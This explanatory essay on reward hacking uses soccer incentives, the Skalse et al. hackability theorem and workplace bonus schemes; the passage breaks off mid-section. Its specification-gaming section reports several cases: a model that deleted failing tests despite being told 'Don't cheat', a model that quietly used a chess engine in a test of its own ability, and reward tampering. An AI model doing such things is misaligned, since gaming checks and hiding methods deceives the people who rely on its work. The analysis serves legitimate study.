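# Reward hacking and the soccer-team analogy: what human teams and incentive schemes show about AI systems

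## Reward hacking, its definition, and the soccer-team analogy

Reward hacking means doing well on a stated reward at the expense of the goal the reward stands in for. Computer scientists use the term mainly for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical score. People who work for a bonus can do much the same, so explanations of the idea often start with a human example.

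A soccer coach wants to win matches, but wins are infrequent and depend partly on luck and on the opponent, so the coach would like to reward something that happens more often. In past seasons the team tended to win when it had many shots on target (shots that go in unless somebody saves them), so the coach offers the players a bonus for each one. The players start shooting from thirty metres out, and also when a team-mate stands unmarked in front of the goal. Most of these shots roll into the goalkeeper's hands, and the other side gets the ball. The team has more shots on target and the coach pays more in bonuses, but the team wins fewer matches than before the bonus.

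This story is a teaching device with no established author. The closest published examples come from real clubs. *Zabaleta's Law* (Davies, 2023) repeats anecdotes from *Expected Goals*, Rory Smith's book about football data, and presents them as better examples of gaming a measure than the usual story of Russian nail factories. Pablo Zabaleta, a right-back at Manchester City, sprinted across the field during lulls in play to raise his total distance and number of high-intensity runs. The defender Tal Ben Haim had a reputation for endless short passes to his partner in defence, which kept his pass-completion percentage high. It is less clear whether these habits ever lost their clubs a match, and Zabaleta's sprints during lulls probably did not.

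*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, introduces the idea with King Midas, who wishes that everything he touches would turn to gold and loses his food, water and daughter. Midas gets only one wish, while a soccer team plays every week, changes its habits gradually and has a coach who can rewrite the bonus. In those respects, the team is closer to how engineers train AI systems.

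### Rewards, returns and policies

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it try actions, scoring the results, and making the actions that led to higher scores more likely. The score is a number called the reward, and the rule that assigns it is called the reward function.

Researchers who train programs to play simulated soccer list their rewards in short tables that look much like bonus schemes. *Diversity is Strength* (2023) gives a team 2 points for a win, 1 for a goal and 0.2 for gaining possession, and deducts the same amounts for a defeat, a goal conceded and a loss of possession. The smaller items are shaping rewards, which speed up learning by rewarding intermediate steps. Without them, a beginner would have little to learn from because it hardly ever wins. At these rates, recovering the ball ten times earns as many points as winning the match. The equal penalty for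 losing the ball keeps a team from gaining points by giving it away and taking it back.

Other designs are even closer to the coach's bonus. The players in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) receive 1 point when their side scores and lose 1 when it concedes. They also receive a shaping reward for how fast the ball moves towards the centre of the opponents' goal, so a hard shot earns some reward even if the goalkeeper catches it.

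A policy gives the probability that a system will take each possible action in a given situation, such as passing with probability 0.7 or shooting with probability 0.1. The human counterpart is a team's style of play, and experiments with simulated players show that a reward function can shape style directly. *Diversity is Strength* gave some players a small extra reward for holding the ball, to make them more cautious, and gave others an extra reward meant to improve their passing. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025) turns the weights on winning, possession and formation into settings between 0 and 1, which adjust how strongly the players favour each behaviour.

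The return is the total reward that a policy collects, usually with later reward counted for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂, …, the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds only about 0.35. Luck affects any one match, so researchers compare policies by their expected return, the average over many matches, written J(π) for a policy π. Discounting gives frequent small rewards an edge over a large one at the end, which can cause problems. For example, in a team ball game from Ubisoft, players that earned reward for passing soon unlearned scoring, according to *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020).

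The intended goal, or true objective, is what the designer, coach or employer wants. The proxy objective is the measurable quantity that they reward in its place. In a 2016 post about a racing boat that collected points instead of finishing the race, the AI company OpenAI described such proxies as "imperfect but easily measured" (*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*), which also describes a count of shots on target. One reason proxies so often take this form, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy), is that people who write reward functions tend to mix what they want with their beliefs about how to get it. The bonus for shots on target, for example, rewards a means to winning as if it were an end.

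### Where the parts match

The table lists the parts of the story beside the parts of reinforcement learning. The analogy treats the team as a single learner, although many simulated teams consist of several learners that share rewards.

| Soccer team | Reinforcement learning | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Coach | Designer of the system | Well: both want one thing and reward another |
| Bonus rule | Reward function | Partly: players read the rule, while a system in training may have no description of it |
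| Style of play | Policy | Well: both are habits of choice across many situations |
| Season | Training run | Partly: a season has a few dozen matches, a training run may have millions of tries |
| Referee | None | No clean counterpart |

The bonus rule is the most serious problem with the analogy. Soccer players hear about the bonus, want the money and work out how to get it. In RL, the reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the system, and the system doesn't have to represent that number or want it. One comment on the post *Models Don't Get Reward* says that a trained agent may or may not be trying to maximise anything, and that if it is, it may or may not be maximising reward. Unlike the players, who have motives from the start, a trained system acquires any motives it has during training.

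A season is also a poor analogy for a training run. Professional players start a season with nearly all their skill and have long known that goals win matches, while simulated players may start training with random movements.

A soccer referee enforces laws that neither the coach nor the players wrote. In a typical simulation, the designer writes both the rules and the reward, and no independent official punishes a move that scores well but violates the spirit of the exercise. The person who counts the shots, however, has a clear equivalent in the grader, which is the program, person or AI model that scores a system's work.

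### Goodhart's law

The coach's mistake is an example of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In his more technical original wording, as recorded in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

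The coach was right that the team won most matches in which it had many shots on target. A team that controls a match gets into good positions, which produce both shots and goals, so the shots were largely a symptom of good play. Once the coach paid for shots, players also took them from thirty metres, and a shot from that distance is no sign of a good position. The bonus also pushed the count beyond the range the coach had seen. If the old records covered matches with four to eight shots on target, they gave the coach no evidence about a match with fourteen.

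Manheim and Garrabrant add that the size of the effect depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. Rough measures of this optimisation pressure include the number of tries and how far behaviour has moved from the ordinary. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe how optimising an imperfect proxy past some critical point typically lowers performance on the true objective. Before that point, the proxy may be useful. For example, a modest bonus for shots could help a team that passes sideways too much.

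### Specification gaming and tampering

Reward hacking is a type of specification gaming. A system games its specification when it meets the letter of a task description but defeats its purpose, whether or not that description is a reward. The explainer *What is Reward Hacking?* uses "reward hacking" only for RL systems whose objective is a reward function. In practice, usage is looser, and *Reward Function Design*, an essay on the alignment of future AI systems, treats the two terms as synonyms.

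Reward hacking is not always specification gaming, though. *steve2152's shortform* includes a forum exchange about a customer who asks OpenAI's model o3 to debug some code and adds "Don't cheat", and the model deletes the tests that the code was failing. Many people would call this reward hacking. It is hard to call it specification gaming, since the model broke the specification it was given, and the other participant in the exchange agreed. If the customer had asked only for code that passes all tests, deleting them would have satisfied the request in an unintended way, and both labels would fit.

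Calling a behavior reward hacking also presupposes that one can specify the intended goal. *Reward-Hacking is Potentially Ill-Defined* (Hoang, 2026) illustrates this by repeating an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has to show its "ability to play chess" against a strong program. The model quietly used a chess engine, Stockfish, in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, engine use fell to 0 of 5 attempts. Hoang suggests that the model may reasonably have counted its tools as part of its ability. However, five attempts are few, and the definition would also discourage engine use by a model that had understood the intended goal from the start.

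Tampering with the reward signal differs in that the system corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance its sensors or the memory that stores the score. *Against Proxy*, a philosophy paper, calls this wireheading. The soccer equivalent is bribing the person who counts the shots. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the border between the two imprecise because a reward function could in principle penalise any tampering whose effects show up in the state of the world.

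Diving is a good example of something near that border. *Optimized for Something other than Winning*, an essay on sport and Goodhart's law, describes players who fall dramatically to persuade the referee that an opponent fouled them. They leave the referee's notebook alone and work on what the referee sees. A robot that Skalse and colleagues mention did something similar when it placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, and so fooled the model that scored it. (Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal from a correct reward, is a separate problem.)

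### The formal definition

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. It compares two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, over some set of policies in some environment. The pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ is the true reward, the proxy is hackable when some change of policy within the set raises expected proxy return and lowers expected true return. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable.

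Suppose the team can play in three ways. The numbers are invented.

| Style of play | Shots on target per match | Matches won |
|---|---|---|
| Patient build-up | 5 | 60% |
| Quick attack | 7 | 65% |
| Long-range shooting | 14 | 35% |

A coach who has seen only patient build-up and quick attack has no reason to worry about the bonus. The quick attack produces more shots and more wins, so both measures rank the two styles the same way, and the bonus is unhackable on that set. Adding long-range shooting makes the bonus hackable. A team that switches to it from the quick attack doubles its shots, from 7 to 14, but its share of wins drops from 65% to 35%. The bonus rule is the same in both cases, but hackability always depends on the set of available policies.

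Under this definition, a proxy can score two styles equally and still be unhackable. A bonus that paid the same for patient build-up and the quick attack, and nothing for long-range shooting, would be unhackable on all three styles because it would never favour the worse of two. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a simplification of the true reward if it treats some better and worse options as equal but never ranks a worse option above a better one.

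A simplified reward can look sensible and still be hackable. The paper gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each room at 1. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Rounding can also make a reward hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same reward is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together earn more than the kitchen but are worth less. The paper's rule of thumb is that a designer may leave out details as long as all of them together matter less than any single detail that stays in.

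### The theorem, and why linearity makes it so strong

Three fixed styles form a very small set. Skalse and colleagues also asked what happens when the set contains every stochastic policy, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to actions in each situation. They use the standard model in RL, a Markov decision process, with finitely many situations and actions and fixed probabilities for which situation follows which action. Rewards depend only on the current step, and the policies are stationary, meaning they respond only to the current situation.

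The statement needs three definitions:

- A reward function is trivial on a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same expected return under it.
- Two reward functions are equivalent on a set if they put its policies in the same order, ties included.
- A set contains an open set if it has at least one policy whose action probabilities can all shift slightly, in any direction, without leaving the set.

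According to the theorem, if a set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions can be unhackable on it only if at least one of them is trivial there or the two are equivalent there. This applies to the set of all stationary stochastic policies, which contains an open set. The paper's abstract mentions only the case in which one reward is constant, but the theorem also allows two rewards that rank all policies identically, such as a reward and the same reward doubled.

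This result means that, across all possible ways to play, a safe bonus must either pay the same whatever the team does or rank every way of playing exactly as the coach would. The only exception is when the coach does not care how the team plays.

The reason lies in how expected return adds up. Take every combination of situation and action, count how often a policy produces it, with later visits counted for less, multiply each count by the reward for that combination, and sum:

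J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where s is a situation, a is an action and F(s, a) is the discounted visit count under π. The sum works like a shopping bill. The visit counts are quantities and the rewards are prices, so the proxy and the true reward are two price lists for the same goods. The bill is linear in the quantities: halfway between two baskets lies a basket that costs exactly the average of the two, on both lists.

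A bonus can be unhackable when the team always plays a single style but hackable when it mixes styles. Suppose the squad replaces long-range shooting with a high press. Patient build-up now produces 5 shots on target per match and wins 60% of matches, the quick attack produces 7 and wins 65%, and the high press produces 8 and wins 75%. Shots and wins rank the three styles in the same order, so the bonus is unhackable on this set. But if the team tosses a coin before each match to choose between patient build-up and the high press, it will average 6.5 shots and win 67.5% of its matches. Switching from the coin toss to the quick attack then raises the bonus but lowers the win rate. The coach could rule this out for every mix of build-up and high press only if the quick attack won exactly 70% of matches, because each extra shot would then go with five more percentage points and the two measures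 would be equivalent.

A coin toss at kick-off slightly misrepresents a stationary policy, because the team has to remember the result for the rest of the match and a stationary policy has no memory. Randomising afresh at every moment leads to different behaviour. Someone in a corridor who picks left or right once and sticks to it reaches one end, while someone who picks again at each step dithers in the middle. Skalse and colleagues address this by showing that, within an open set, small changes in action probabilities can produce small changes in the visit counts in every feasible direction.

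The rest of the proof is geometric. The visit counts that give the same proxy return as any such policy form a flat surface through it, and those that give the same true return form another. If the surfaces differ, they cross, and the proxy return rises while the true return falls in a wedge between them. The wedge disappears only if the surfaces coincide and both returns rise on the same side. Because both returns are linear, if they agree in this way at one point, they agree across the whole set.

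The theorem still applies when silly policies are excluded, because the set of policies within some margin of the best return still contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. Finite sets are different. If at least two policies in a finite set differ in their visit counts, then for any true reward there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to it. The bonus that merged patient build-up with the quick attack was one such proxy. This strict kind of safety therefore comes from limiting what the system can do. A coach who could hold the team to three styles would be in a much better position than one who could not.

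### What hackability leaves open

The theorem does not imply that training on a proxy always ends badly. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition requires only that a harmful change of policy exists somewhere in the set, and training may never find it. For example, a patient team that starts to earn the shot bonus might discover the quick attack, raise its wins from 60% to 65% and keep playing that way.

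The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence against the proxy. Most of these cases are harmless. In the paper's example, a system that learns to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, and this is not a fault in the dishwashing reward. The paper identifies one worrying case, in which simple behaviour with high true reward and low proxy reward may appear early in training and win the designer's trust, and further optimisation of the proxy then drives the true reward down.

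Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often hacking happens. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier work by Pan and others, who deliberately built faulty proxies for a range of simulated tasks. Optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings, so even a proxy designed to be wrong did not always cause it.

Nor does hackability indicate how bad the outcome is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a hackable pair leaves open whether the policy that results from training is beneficial or detrimental, let alone catastrophic. They propose to judge a system against its baseline value, the value that people would get if nobody deployed the system at all. (The definition by correlated proxies, from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, likewise compares a policy with a reference policy.)

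In the soccer example, whether the bonus does harm depends on how often the team won before the coach introduced it. Long-range shooting wins 35% of matches. If the team used to win 60%, the bonus made its results much worse. If it used to win 20%, the same bonus and the same style of play improved its results, even though the quick attack would have been far better. The ranking of the three styles and the verdict on hackability are the same in both cases.

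### Four questions for every case

A definition based only on rankings leaves out most of the differences between a soccer team and a computer program. Four questions cover those differences, and they apply to every human and AI case that follows.

- Did the party that gamed the reward know the intended goal? The soccer players certainly did, since everyone in the stadium knows that a team is supposed to win. A simulated player trained on shots alone has no other source of information about what its designer wanted. Language models are harder to place, because they read instructions.

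- Did it act in order to get the reward, or did the reward only shape it? Choosing actions because of what one believes the grader will reward is called reward-seeking. The players in the story are reward-seeking. But picture a youth academy that quietly keeps the children who shoot most and sends the rest home. After ten years it has a team of long-range shooters, none of whom has ever heard of a bonus.

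- How hard did anyone push the proxy? A small bonus over a few matches may move a team from patient build-up to the quick attack and no further. Millions of tries in a simulator will probably find the long shots.

- What happened when somebody changed the rule? Players who shoot for the money can stop at the next match if the coach starts to pay for wins instead. The academy's graduates would go on shooting until someone retrained them. The response to a new rule is therefore some of the best available evidence on whether the party was seeking the reward or had only been shaped by it, although players who have spent a whole season shooting on sight may find the habit hard to break too.

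## Real soccer teams: the 1994 own goals and three points for a win

The coach in the story rewarded shots, while tournaments reward teams with points and goal difference. In January 1994, one tournament's rules gave a national team a good reason to score an own goal.

### Barbados against Grenada

Barbados and Grenada met at the Barbados National Stadium on 27 January 1994, in the last match of a three-team qualifying group for the Caribbean Cup. The organisers did not allow draws, so teams that were level after 90 minutes played extra time. The first goal in extra time, the "golden goal", ended the match and counted as two goals.

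Grenada had already benefited from this rule two days earlier, when a single golden goal gave it a 2–0 win over Puerto Rico. Barbados had lost 1–0 to Puerto Rico, so a win over Grenada would put all three teams on three points, and goal difference would decide who went through. Grenada started the match on +2 and Barbados on −1. A one-goal win would leave Barbados behind Grenada, 0 to +1, while a two-goal win would put it ahead, +1 to 0.

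Barbados led 2–0 until the 83rd minute, when Grenada scored. A 2–1 win would still eliminate Barbados from the tournament. Its players attacked for a few minutes without scoring. In the 87th minute they stopped attacking, and the defender Terry Sealey and the goalkeeper Horace Stoute passed the ball to each other near their own goal. Sealey then kicked it into the net to make the score 2–2.

With about three minutes left, the Grenadian players understood the plan. A goal in either net would qualify them, since they would either win the match or lose it by only one goal, 3–2. Grenada therefore tried to score at both ends while Barbados defended both, and neither side scored before the 90 minutes were up. Grenada's manager, James Clarkson, complained after the match that his players "did not even know which direction to attack". In extra time Trevor Thorne scored for Barbados, the goal counted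 double, and the match ended 4–2.

### The arithmetic of the own goal

Rough, illustrative numbers show why Sealey was right, though nobody knows the real chances. A team that averages 1.5 goals per match scores in about 5% of three-minute periods, so at 2–1 with three minutes left, Barbados had about a 5% chance of qualifying. At 2–2, it had to keep Grenada from scoring at either end and then win extra time, which was roughly even because whichever team scored first would go through.

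If s is the chance of surviving the last three minutes at 2–2, the own goal gave Barbados a 0.5 × s chance of advancing. With s = 0.8, that is 40%, eight times the chance from attacking. The own goal was the better choice as long as s was above 0.1, meaning Grenada had less than a 90% chance of scoring in either net within three minutes.

Attacking first also made sense. If Barbados had scored the own goal with six minutes left, it would have had to survive two such spells, and its chance would have been 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 32%. By attacking for three minutes and scoring the own goal only if that failed, it had a chance of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4, or 43%.

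### Whose goal did Barbados defeat?

Barbados's coach and players all wanted to reach the finals, and the own goal helped them do it. Qualifying was itself what they wanted, rather than a proxy for it. In the story of the shot bonus, by contrast, the players gained at their coach's expense.

The organisers presumably made the golden goal count double so that teams would try to win, but they got a match in which one side scored against itself and the other tried to. Yates, in *Losing to Win*, calls this a perverse incentive, meaning a rule change that leads to the opposite of the intended behaviour. The own goal was reward hacking when judged by the organisers' purpose, and it was also correct play under a bad rule. It can be both because reward hacking describes how a reward relates to its intended purpose and does not imply that the player did anything wrong. FIFA, soccer's world governing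 body, took a similar view and did not punish Barbados, which had broken no rule. Clarkson felt cheated, but he blamed whoever had invented the rule.

Ordinary rules can also give a team a reason not to win or not to score, because a tournament can reward something other than playing to win each match. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany and Austria played out a 1–0 West German win that sent both teams through and eliminated Algeria. In the 1998 Tiger Cup, an Indonesian defender deliberately scored an own goal against Thailand so that his team would avoid the hosts, Vietnam, in the semi-final.

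Teams sometimes score deliberate own goals for reasons other than gaining from the rules. The players of SO l'Emyrne, a club in Madagascar, scored 149 in one match to protest against refereeing decisions in their previous game. An observer could not tell this protest from Sealey's plan just by seeing the ball go into the wrong net, and would need to know what each team stood to gain. Anyone who tries to infer an AI system's motives from its behaviour has the same problem.

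### Three points for a win

The Caribbean Cup rule lasted for one tournament and was used only five times in qualifying. Economists have far more data on a much larger change in soccer's rewards, the increase from two points to three for a win. English soccer made the change in 1981, FIFA adopted it for the 1994 World Cup, and other leagues followed from 1995. A draw was still worth one point and a defeat nothing. FIFA wanted more attacking soccer and more goals.

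A team that is level late in a match can settle for the draw or attack at the risk of losing. If attacking always leads to a win or a loss, then under the two-point rule it earns more points on average than a draw when the team would win more than half the time. With three points for a win, the team needs to win only more than a third of the time, which gives it more reason to attack, as FIFA wanted.

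The third point for a win also makes a lead more valuable. A leading team used to lose one point by conceding an equaliser and now loses two, so it has twice as much reason to bring on an extra defender or pull down an opponent who is running clear. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which effect is larger.

In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Garicano and Palacios-Huerta studied this in the Spanish league. They compared 1994/95, the last season with two points for a win, with 1998/99, when teams had had time to adapt to the new rule. Their control was a second competition in which the same clubs played under unchanged incentives. If fouls had increased equally in both competitions, the likely cause would have been a general trend in playing style, so they attributed to the new rule only the change in the league beyond the change in the other competition.

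Teams put more effort into attacking, but also into what economists call sabotage, or making a rival do worse. In *Tras la senda de Galileo*, a later survey of research on sport, Palacios-Huerta reports more shots on target and corners, but also more fouls and yellow cards. The number of goals did not change. Teams that were ahead used more defenders, scored less and allowed their opponents fewer attempts. Attendance fell, and clubs that fouled more drew smaller crowds at away games.

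A league official who judged the reform by shots on target would have mistakenly called it a success. The invented coach made the same mistake, although nobody in Spain was being paid for shots.

del Corral, Prieto-Rodríguez and Simmons (2010), in *The Effect of Incentives on Sabotage*, questioned the choice of seasons. In 1998/99 FIFA also made the tackle from behind an offence worthy of dismissal, so some of the extra cards might have come from that rule. The control competition should remove much of this problem, provided that referees applied the tackling rule in the same way there. del Corral and colleagues instead compared two adjacent seasons, 1994/95 and 1995/96, and looked at red cards, which cost a team a player for the rest of the match. They split the dismissals by whether the offender's team was losing, drawing or winning at the time.

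| Team's position at the time | Red cards per match, two points for a win | Red cards per match, three points for a win |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Drawing | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Winning | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The rate for winning teams nearly doubled, while the rate for losing teams fell. This is roughly what we would expect if players weigh a foul against the points at stake, because a lead had become more valuable while an equaliser still earned a trailing team only one point. The pattern held when del Corral and colleagues controlled for the clubs, the referees, local rivalries and the minute of play. When they ignored the score, they found no significant difference between the seasons, because the changes for winning and losing teams cancelled out.

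This evidence has its own weaknesses. Red cards are rare, and the rates for winning teams correspond to fewer than thirty dismissals in the first season and about sixty in the second. The study had no control competition. It also counted only the offences that referees saw and punished, and assumed that these rise and fall with the ones they missed.

### Other leagues

Results from other countries vary, but most show a larger effect on draws than on attacking play. Dilger and Geyer, in *Are Three Points for a Win Really Better Than Two?*, compared German league matches with cup matches, which award no points. After the switch to three points, the league had fewer draws and more narrow wins, and leading teams became more defensive. Stockholm University's *Three points for a win rule didn't make football more offensive* similarly reports that teams scored enough to win and then defended enough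 to keep the lead.

*Does the three-point rule make soccer more exciting? (2016)* is even less favourable to the rule. It covers the Bundesliga, Germany's top league, and reports no evidence of more goals or more decisive matches. The only sign of the intended effect was that teams behind at half-time scored somewhat more in the second half.

Others found that the rule worked. Dilger and Froböse (2018), in *Effects of the Three-Point Rule in German Amateur Football*, report significantly fewer draws and significantly more goals in the amateur leagues of Westphalia. In data from 35 countries between 1978 and 2007, about two thirds of the countries had significantly more goals after adopting the rule, and a similar share had fewer draws. Most of the effects were small, however, and goals decreased in Austria, the Czech Republic and Germany. The English First Division averaged 2.5 goals per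 match in the decade before the change and 2.6 in the decade after.

It is also unclear whether the rule caused the fall in draws. According to *Why the three-point rule failed to sufficiently reduce the number of draws in soccer*, draws started to fall two seasons before leagues introduced the rule. An existing trend seems at least as likely an explanation as teams anticipating the change, since it is hard to see why they would give up a draw before a win was worth more.

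The three-point rule is a much milder case than the Barbados match. The leagues awarded more points for wins and generally got fewer draws. They had hoped that teams would win by attacking, but a team earns the same points by scoring once and protecting the lead.

Ice hockey's attempt to reduce draws had a clearer side effect. From 1999/2000 the National Hockey League gave a team that lost in overtime one point instead of none. Ties became less common, but a study by Abrevaya, cited by del Corral and colleagues, found that more games reached overtime. A game decided in overtime now gave the two teams three points between them, compared with two for a game decided in normal time, so both teams could gain by staying level until the end of normal time.

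### Tactical fouls and diving

The extra fouls in Spain raise the question of what punishing a foul is for. In a tactical foul, a player breaks a rule deliberately and openly because the expected benefit exceeds the punishment. Suppose a counter-attack has a 20% chance of ending in a goal, and a free kick from the halfway line has a 2% chance. A defender who trips the attacker gets a yellow card but saves his team 0.18 goals on average.

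Some philosophers of sport defend such fouls. Robert Simon distinguishes penalties that punish forbidden behaviour from penalties that a team may choose to accept as part of a permitted strategy. His main example is a basketball team that fouls late in the game to stop the clock. Simon considers the foul legitimate if the free throws reasonably compensate the other team. Other defenders appeal to the "ethos" of a game, the conventions players accept in addition to the written rules.

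Imbrišević (2018), in *The Strategic Foul and Contract Law*, replies that Simon confuses a penalty with a fee. Buying a hunting licence entitles a hunter to hunt, but accepting a yellow card does not entitle a player to trip people. The rule forbids tripping, and the penalty clause does not give players a choice between obeying the rule and accepting the penalty. Imbrišević compares the tactical foul to "efficient breach" in contract law, where a seller breaks a contract because another buyer offers more, compensates the first buyer and keeps the difference. The first buyer wanted the goods and may not see the money as an equal substitute, just as the fouled team wanted its counter-attack.

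Imbrišević may be right about what the rules mean, but the Spanish red cards suggest that many players break them when they think the benefit outweighs the punishment. Players who obeyed the rules as commands would have had no reason to foul more when a lead became worth an extra point. Some of the increase could be accidental, since a team that defends harder will also mistime more tackles.

For AI systems trained on reward alone, Simon's view is true by construction. The reward function can forbid an action only by subtracting from the return, so the system will learn to take the action whenever it earns more than the penalty. A human player can at least understand that a foul is wrong as well as penalized.

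Harsher penalties and better enforcement do not always help. When English referees had to send players off for tackles from behind, red cards did not increase but yellow cards did, which suggests that players switched to lesser offences. Palacios-Huerta reports that adding a third referee in American college basketball reduced the number of fouls called by more than 30%, but trials with an additional referee in ice hockey did not reduce recorded fouls. Since more referees catch a larger share of fouls, players could have committed fewer even if the recorded number stayed the same.

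Unlike a tactical foul, a dive has to deceive the referee. The laws forbid diving, but a player who really was touched may exaggerate the pain, and the line between exaggerating and diving is hard to draw. Players can also benefit from a correct decision. In the 2006 World Cup final, the Italian defender Marco Materazzi provoked France's Zinedine Zidane, who headbutted him and received a red card, so Italy played the rest of the match against ten men.

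### Is an unwritten rule harder to game?

The essayist who treats diving as a case of Goodhart's law thinks cricket has a defence that soccer lacks. The preamble to the laws of cricket mentions a "spirit" of the game, which nobody has fully defined. In a match between England and Australia, the England batter Jonny Bairstow stepped forward because he thought play had stopped, and the Australian wicketkeeper Alex Carey got him out by throwing the ball at the stumps. Everyone agreed that this was legal, but the two captains disagreed about whether it was in the spirit of the game.

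The essayist argues that players can search a written rule for gaps before they act, but cannot do this with a standard that others apply afterwards. When somebody invents a new tactic, the cricket world argues about it. It came to accept the switch hit, in which a batter changes stance as the ball arrives, but rejected underarm bowling, which was legal when an Australian team used it and which the lawmakers then banned. Respecting the spirit of the game can also mean giving up an advantage, as when the Indian captain MS Dhoni called an English batter back after India had legitimately got him out. A comparison with soccer offers some evidence for this. According to *World Cup*, in the London Review of Books, cricketers who know they are out often leave without waiting for the umpire, while few professional footballers would volunteer that a goal should not count.

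One reader of the essay objected that a soccer foul is also whatever the referee decides it is, so a clever player in either soccer or cricket will study the judges and predict what they will tolerate. The essayist accepted that someone could game the spirit of cricket in principle, and claimed only that it is much harder than gaming written rules. Another reader objected to judging after the fact. Children cannot learn soccer from verdicts alone, this reader argued, so the judges have to explain what they want, and an explanation detailed enough for people to play well is also detailed enough for them to exploit.

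A third objection was that cricket may attract less money than soccer, and therefore fewer people who will do anything to win. If so, the spirit of the game has survived because nobody has tried hard to get around it. Unwritten rules also fail when one side stops observing them. In a 1908 baseball game, Fred Merkle of the Giants followed the custom of the time and did not run to second base after an apparently winning hit. The Cubs enforced the written rule, and the run did not count.

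Soccer also has an unwritten code, usually called fair play, which another reader argued shapes diving without preventing it. Players avoid the most blatant dives and exaggerate about as much as their colleagues will accept. Hockey's unwritten code even allows fist fights that the written rules forbid. Defenders of tactical fouls also appeal to the ethos of a game. An unwritten standard can therefore excuse gaming as well as discourage it, depending on what players consider normal.

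Several readers preferred changing the rules whenever somebody exploits them. Basketball introduced a shot clock after a team took the lead and then just passed the ball around. American football revises its rules every year, and Formula 1 regularly bans the latest technical trick. This approach requires someone to notice the exploit and accept that it will work at least once, as it did for Barbados. But it has a better record than relying on the spirit of cricket, because it doesn't depend on the players' restraint. Soccer could use it against time-wasting by stopping the clock during goal kicks, throw-ins and substitutions, so that leading teams would no longer have a reason to delay them.

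### The four questions

In all these cases, the soccer players knew the intended objective and acted in order to get the reward. Clarkson's players were confused about which way to attack only because they knew which way teams normally attack. Barbados had no earlier matches in which to discover by accident that own goals could help, so its players must have worked this out from the rule, and Grenada found the best reply within three minutes. A system that learns only by trial and error would have to score the own goal by chance during training and then repeat it many times before it became a habit.

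The number of tries is therefore a poor measure of how hard Barbados pushed the rule. The players behaved very strangely in a single match because they could reason about what the rule implied. Whole leagues spent years exploiting the three-point rule, with a lot of money at stake, but the typical result was only a modest shift towards fouling and defending because the loophole was smaller.

When the rules changed, behaviour changed quickly. The Caribbean Cup organisers dropped the double goal after the tournament, which removed any reason to copy Sealey. In Spain, the pattern of red cards shifted in the first season with three points for a win. Garicano and Palacios-Huerta provide stronger evidence that players were responding to the reward, because the same clubs changed their play in the league relative to a competition that kept its old incentives. If the fouling were merely a habit,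 it would not have depended on the competition. The comparison with AI is therefore closest for a model that can read a description of its task and work out how a grader will score it, and much weaker for a system that has only ever received a numerical reward.

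## Workplaces and schools: what pay for measured results does

A soccer season ends with a league table, but most work has no result that definite. A school can count correct answers more easily than it can tell whether its pupils have learned to think. A repair firm knows how many windows its staff fitted today, but not how many will leak. Economists and management scholars have studied what happens when employers pay for the part of the work they can count.

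### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

The best-known description of the problem is Kerr's 1975 article *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*. The updated version (Kerr, 1995) begins with the observation that most organisms, whether monkeys, rats or human beings, find out which activities earn a reward and then do them, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. That may be a fair prediction of behaviour, but a professor can read the promotion criteria and plan accordingly, whereas a rat presses the lever that has produced food before.

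Professors are one of Kerr's examples. The blog post *on folly of universities* (2013) quotes a passage in which Kerr writes that society hopes professors will not neglect their teaching but rewards them almost entirely for research and publications. Stollak (2012), in *Politics and Work*, summarises another example, about American soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam. The soldiers wanted to go home in both wars. In the Second World War they had to win first, but in Vietnam they went home at the end of a fixed tour of duty, whether or not the war was going well.

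Kerr's remedy was to align rewards with the behaviour the organisation wants. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter on management accounting, criticises later research for reducing this to bonus schemes, as if measuring and paying for a behaviour were enough to get it. By then, economists had already explained precisely why it might not be enough.

### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and essay writing and drill the basic skills the tests covered.

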